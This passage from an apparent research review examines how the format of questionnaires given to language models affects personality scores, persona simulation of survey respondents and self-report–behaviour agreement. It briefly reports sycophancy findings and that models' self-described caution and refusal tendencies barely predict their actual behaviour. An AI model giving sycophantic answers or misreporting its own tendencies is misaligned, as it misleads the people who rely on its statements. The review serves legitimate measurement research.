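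Comparing different models avoids this problem if their scores differ reliably. Among the 11 models, those with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected from research on people. But those with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what was expected, and the other six links between traits and tasks were not significant.

Contreras (2026) made a larger comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, rather than using a human inventory. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The answers formed five reliable scales, with alphas of at least 0.93, and the models' scores barely changed between repeated runs.

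To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them. Across the five scales, the average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity. For guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, it was −0.14, although people rated this quality most reliably. Even with imperfect ratings, the correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78. Giving items in separate contexts can therefore produce very stable scores that predict little about behaviour.

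*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality correlated weakly or negatively with their behaviour in related tasks. Some of the models that behaved in the most sexist or racist ways had the lowest scores on the corresponding tests, so a low score could mislead someone choosing a model.

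### The limited lesson for inventories

In the sycophancy results, the models' stated intentions matched their decisions when both were in the same conversation, but not when they were in separate ones. This shows that a shared context can produce agreement. Questionnaire answers given in one conversation could agree for the same reason, especially since a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. A coherent profile from one conversation is therefore weak evidence of how the model will act in another.

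Kocielnik and colleagues varied whether the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, but they always gave the Big Five Inventory as one block. We therefore can't tell from their results whether answers to items given one at a time would have predicted behaviour better.

In the other studies, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues put one statement in each prompt, and Contreras used a fresh conversation for every item, yet both found little connection between the answers and behaviour. Poor prediction is therefore no reason to prefer either way of asking, and the studies differ too much in their models, tasks and analyses to usefully compare their correlations.

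A direct test would give the same inventory to the same models one item at a time and all at once, and always measure behaviour in a new conversation. It would need many models, or simulated characters with repeatable scores, because otherwise the scores from either version could predict little.

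## Which way of asking reproduces human respondents better?

When researchers want a model to answer as a described person, they judge each way of asking by how closely the model's answers match that person's real ones.

The procedure that best reproduces human respondents can be wrong for measuring the model's own tendencies. If earlier answers influence later ones, a score for the model itself partly reflects the questionnaire. But real respondents also fill in the whole list, and their answers are related, so a simulation may need some of the same influence to resemble them. Good results in a role can't show which of a model's own profiles is right, because there are no known correct scores for the model itself.

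### Matching a person and matching a group

A simulation can be right about individuals or right about the group as a whole, and researchers measure the two separately. Suppose that n people have answered a question and that the model has answered it once in the role of each. If yᵢ is person i's answer and xᵢ the simulated one, then:

individual error = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

group distance = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

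The brackets around the i in the second formula mean that both sets of answers are first sorted from lowest to highest, so it no longer matters who gave which answer. Statisticians call the first measure the mean absolute error and the second the Wasserstein distance. In the following invented example, two people rate something 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulated answers | Individual error | Group distance |
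|---|---|---|
| 30 and 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 and 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 and 20 | 60 | 0 |

The last simulation reproduces the group perfectly but is badly wrong about both people. The individual error is lower for the simulation that gives both people a 50, so a low error can also come from a model that gives everyone a middling answer.

There is a reason to expect shared context to help more with groups than with individuals. Let D be the description of a person, y that person's real answer to an item, and r₁ the model's own answer to an earlier item. The model produced r₁ from the description and chance, so:

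P(y | D, r₁) = P(y | D)

The model's earlier answer adds no information about the real person beyond what was in the description. It can make the simulated answers consistent with each other, and the other items may help the model interpret the scale or use the description better. But the earlier answer can't show that this particular employee is unusually anxious. In Hsu, Chou and Chen's experiment, by contrast, the prompt contained the student's real answers, which do add information about the student.

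### A modest gain for groups

The largest comparison of all three modes is Kreutner and colleagues' simulated survey. It simulated 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study, a survey of US voters, who had rated 16 groups, such as Democrats, Muslims, immigrants and women, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For each respondent, the prompt gave details such as age, race, education, income, ideology and party. Ten models answered in each mode with three random seeds, for a total of 10.8 million answers.

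The researchers calculated the group distance separately for people of the same gender, race and ideology, then took a weighted average. These are the results for six of the models, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Model | Single-item | Sequential | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 15.21 | 13.88 | 13.68 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 15.17 | 14.00 | 14.26 |
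| Gemma 3 (4B) | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 27.52 | 18.66 | 18.15 |

For Llama 3.3, the model that Kreutner and colleagues used as their reference, presenting the whole list at once reduced the distance from human responses by 1.2 points, or about 8 percent. The reduction was statistically significant, but a distance of 13.6 points remained. The other two large models improved by similar or slightly larger amounts.

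Presenting the whole list reproduced human respondents better than presenting single items in eight of the ten models, and a sequential conversation did so in nine. The small models were less predictable. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma did best with single items, while the smallest Llama improved by about a third with either the whole list or the conversation. Neither of these two formats was clearly better than the other, as each was ahead in five models. Having other questions and answers in the context therefore seems to matter more than how the prompt arranges them.

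Llama 3.3 improved on all 16 questions when given the whole list, though significantly on only five. The largest gain, 3.8 points, was for feelings towards gays and lesbians. With the other questions and its earlier answers in the prompt, the model gave more answers near the middle of the scale, as real respondents did. Perhaps a question about a single group leads the model to exaggerate what the person's ideology implies, and a list of 16 groups makes it easier to use 50 as a neutral rating. But GPT-4's Big Five scores moved away from the middle when more items shared a prompt. The direction of the effect therefore seems to vary, so shared context doesn't always bring answers closer to people's.

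These results are about political attitudes, which differ from personality traits in two relevant ways. Six of the 16 questions were about parties, their supporters, liberals or conservatives, and the description already included the person's ideology and party. Demographic details are much less useful for predicting whether someone worries a lot. The feeling ratings also have no reverse-keyed items, so if a model repeats a high or low number from one question to the next, its answers don't contradict each other as they would in a balanced personality inventory.

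### Almost no gain for individuals

The error for individual respondents hardly depended on the mode. For Llama 3.3, it was 17.87 points with single items, 18.23 in a conversation and 17.67 with the whole list. The correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64 in all three. With more than seven thousand respondents, even these small differences in error were statistically significant, but Kreutner and colleagues consider them marginal in practice. This would be expected if the model's own answers add nothing to the information it already has about the person.

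Phi-4-mini did well on one measure and poorly on the other. Its sequential answers had the smallest group distance of any model in any mode, but their correlation with the real answers was only 0.48. It produced a realistic mixture of ratings but often assigned them to the wrong people.

An error of about 18 points is hard to judge without a simple alternative for comparison. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, recommends a naive baseline that predicts each person's answer from their demographic details, using real answers from other respondents. Comparing the two modes can show which is closer to human answers, but not whether either is closer than this baseline.

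Di Cursi and colleagues did include baselines when they compared a single prompt with separate ones, and they tested personality directly. GPT-4 and three small open models filled in the BFI-2 as 125 Facebook users whose posts they had read, and the researchers compared the resulting trait scores with the users' actual scores. They also ran both modes without any posts, to find out how the models answered by default. These are some of the average errors, in points on the scale from 1 to 5:

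| Model and trait | Mode | Error without posts | Error with posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, agreeableness | Whole-inventory | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, extraversion | Whole-inventory | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemma, neuroticism | Whole-inventory | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | Single-item | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, openness | Single-item | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, openness | Single-item | 0.47 | 0.49 |

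Neither mode was better overall. The posts helped most when the model saw the whole inventory at once, perhaps because it could then use them to build one profile across all the items. But the two largest gains occurred where the model's answers without the posts were very poor. The users' median agreeableness was 3.75, so a model that answered 3 to every item would typically have come closer to their scores than Llama did without the posts.

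The prompt with posts also told the model to adopt the writer's perspective, while the prompt without them asked it to answer about itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from playing a human being, regardless of what that person wrote.

Even the lowest errors are weak evidence that the models told individuals apart. The main baseline in Di Cursi and colleagues' study, a random score drawn from a large population sample, had an error of 0.68 for openness. Always guessing the mean would normally beat such a baseline. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, guessing the mean misses by 0.80σ on average, compared with 1.13σ for a random draw. The users' openness scores had a standard deviation of 0.62, so giving everyone the group's average would produce an error of about 0.5. GPT-4 and Gemma did no better than that when given the full posts and asked one item at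 a time.

When GPT-4 was given one item at a time, its error for openness was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. A model that rates nearly everyone as very open would produce this pattern. The most convincing evidence of individual prediction came from GPT-4's agreeableness ratings when it was given the whole inventory. There, the users' posts reduced the error in more than one part of the range, especially among the least agreeable users, but one trait in one model is too little evidence to favour either way of asking.

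When the prompt contained the person's actual trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 reproduced extraversion and neuroticism fairly well, even for people with unusual scores. The researchers tested this only with the whole inventory at once. Asking one item at a time as well would have given a cleaner comparison, because the model no longer had to guess the personality.

### Fictional characters with and without a history

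*CAPE* reports a result that seems to favour shared context when models imitate individuals. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters from works such as *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*, based on descriptions and lines of dialogue. They answered the Big Five Inventory with either no conversation history or the full history. The researchers averaged three runs and compared the trait scores with human annotators' ratings of the characters, leaving out traits whose annotations were too ambiguous.

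| Respondent | Error without history | Error with history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.94 | 6.45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 6.67 | 6.42 |
| Random answers | 8.21 | – |

Including the history reduced the error by 7 percent in GPT-3.5-Turbo and 4 percent in GPT-4-Turbo. These reductions look larger relative to the models' small advantage over random answers. With the history, that advantage grew from 1.27 to 1.76 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 1.54 to 1.79 points for GPT-4-Turbo.

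*CAPE* concludes that answers given with a history agree better with human judgement. Both models show this difference, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives no significance test and no spread across the 32 characters, so a few of them could account for the difference. It also reports errors above 4, which are impossible on the usual 1-to-5 scale, and doesn't state what scale it used. A second measure, which compares the shape of the profiles, barely separates the conditions. Random answers scored 67.4, while the two models scored 67.9 and 68.6 without the history and 68.7 and 68.9 with it.

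Random answers are also an easy baseline to beat, because averaging them over many items and three runs puts every trait close to the middle of the scale. Famous fictional characters tend to have pronounced personalities, so a model can do better than random by knowing only which side of the middle a character falls on. If the history made every profile somewhat more extreme, it would reduce the error further without the model understanding the characters any better.

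Steadier answers could have the same effect. With the history, the agreement rate across the three runs rose from 35 to 51 percent in GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 35 to 48 percent in GPT-4-Turbo. The average of three noisy runs is usually further from the target than the average of three steady ones, even if both centre on the same profile. This would help someone limited to three runs, but more runs without a history might achieve the same.

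It is therefore plausible that a history modestly improves role-play in these two models, both of which are now old. *CAPE* used the characters to help answer whether a history also makes the models' answers as themselves more faithful, but the ratings can't show this because the annotators rated Harry Potter characters rather than GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings may also favour coherence, since a reader's impression of a character is probably more consistent than a real person's answers about themselves.

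### Splitting a questionnaire into parts

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared ways of presenting a questionnaire to newer models. They used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. For each employee they simulated, the models received a profile of 11 details, including age, position and how much recent changes at work affected the employee personally. In the main experiment, the models answered all 68 items in one call. In a smaller comparison, five models answered as 30 of the employees in one call, in three calls divided by questionnaire, or in twelve calls with one subscale each, but never one item at a time.

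The researchers measured how far each subscale score moved from its value in the single call. They divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across the simulated employees, then averaged the size of this ratio over the 12 subscales:

| Model | Three calls | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
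| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Scores would shift somewhat even without splitting. Repeated runs under identical conditions produce a ratio of about 0.09 in samples of 100, which corresponds to roughly 0.16 in samples of 30. Most of the shifts are therefore about two to three times the noise. Llama's ratio of 1.26 is much larger, but a small change in scores can produce a ratio that large. If the simulated employees' scores rose by an average of 0.10 points and the rises had a standard deviation of 0.08, the ratio would be 1.25.

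Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that splitting the questionnaire "degrades persona consistency" and use the single call for their other experiments. But their results show only that splitting changes the answers, because they compared the split answers with those from the single call, not with the real employees' answers. The split answers could be closer to the employees' or further from them.

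### Answers that are too uniform

The single call had its own serious fault, because each simulated employee's answers varied too little. Their standard deviation across the 68 items averaged 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes the same narrow spread in earlier studies that asked models directly for numbers.

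Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report the spread only for the single call, so it is unknown whether presentation changes it. They tried two other ways to increase it on six models. Telling the models to use the whole scale and to vary their answers like a real person raised the standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.99. But the correlations between items became slightly less like those in people, so most of the added variation was not the kind that people have. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees had almost no effect.

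A habit of agreeing doesn't explain the uniformity. The simulated employees were only slightly more inclined to agree than real ones. On the two questionnaires with both kinds of items, answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items were negatively correlated in all 31 models tested for this, with an average correlation of −0.52. Human answers show the same pattern, but Meyer and colleagues found the opposite. The difference can't be attributed to asking all the items in one call, however, because these models were also given descriptions of people, and the correlation was calculated across simulated people rather than across whole models.

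A more likely cause is how the models use the description. On the item "I don't like changes", they based their answers largely on one line of it, which said how personally relevant the changes were to the employee. In this test, 31 models answered the item 20 times as each of 30 employees. Their average answers correlated at −0.72 with that relevance, compared with −0.14 for the real employees' answers, and at only 0.05 with the answers of the employees they were playing.

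*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found something similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions in the role of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. The detail about the participant that was closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. The simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real participants' answers.

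Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two ways a model could make a simulated person too coherent. It could reduce the description to a single idea, such as "hardworking", and base every answer on that. Or it could settle on one point of the scale early in the call and keep returning to it. Giving each item its own context would prevent the second but not the first, because every prompt contains the same description.
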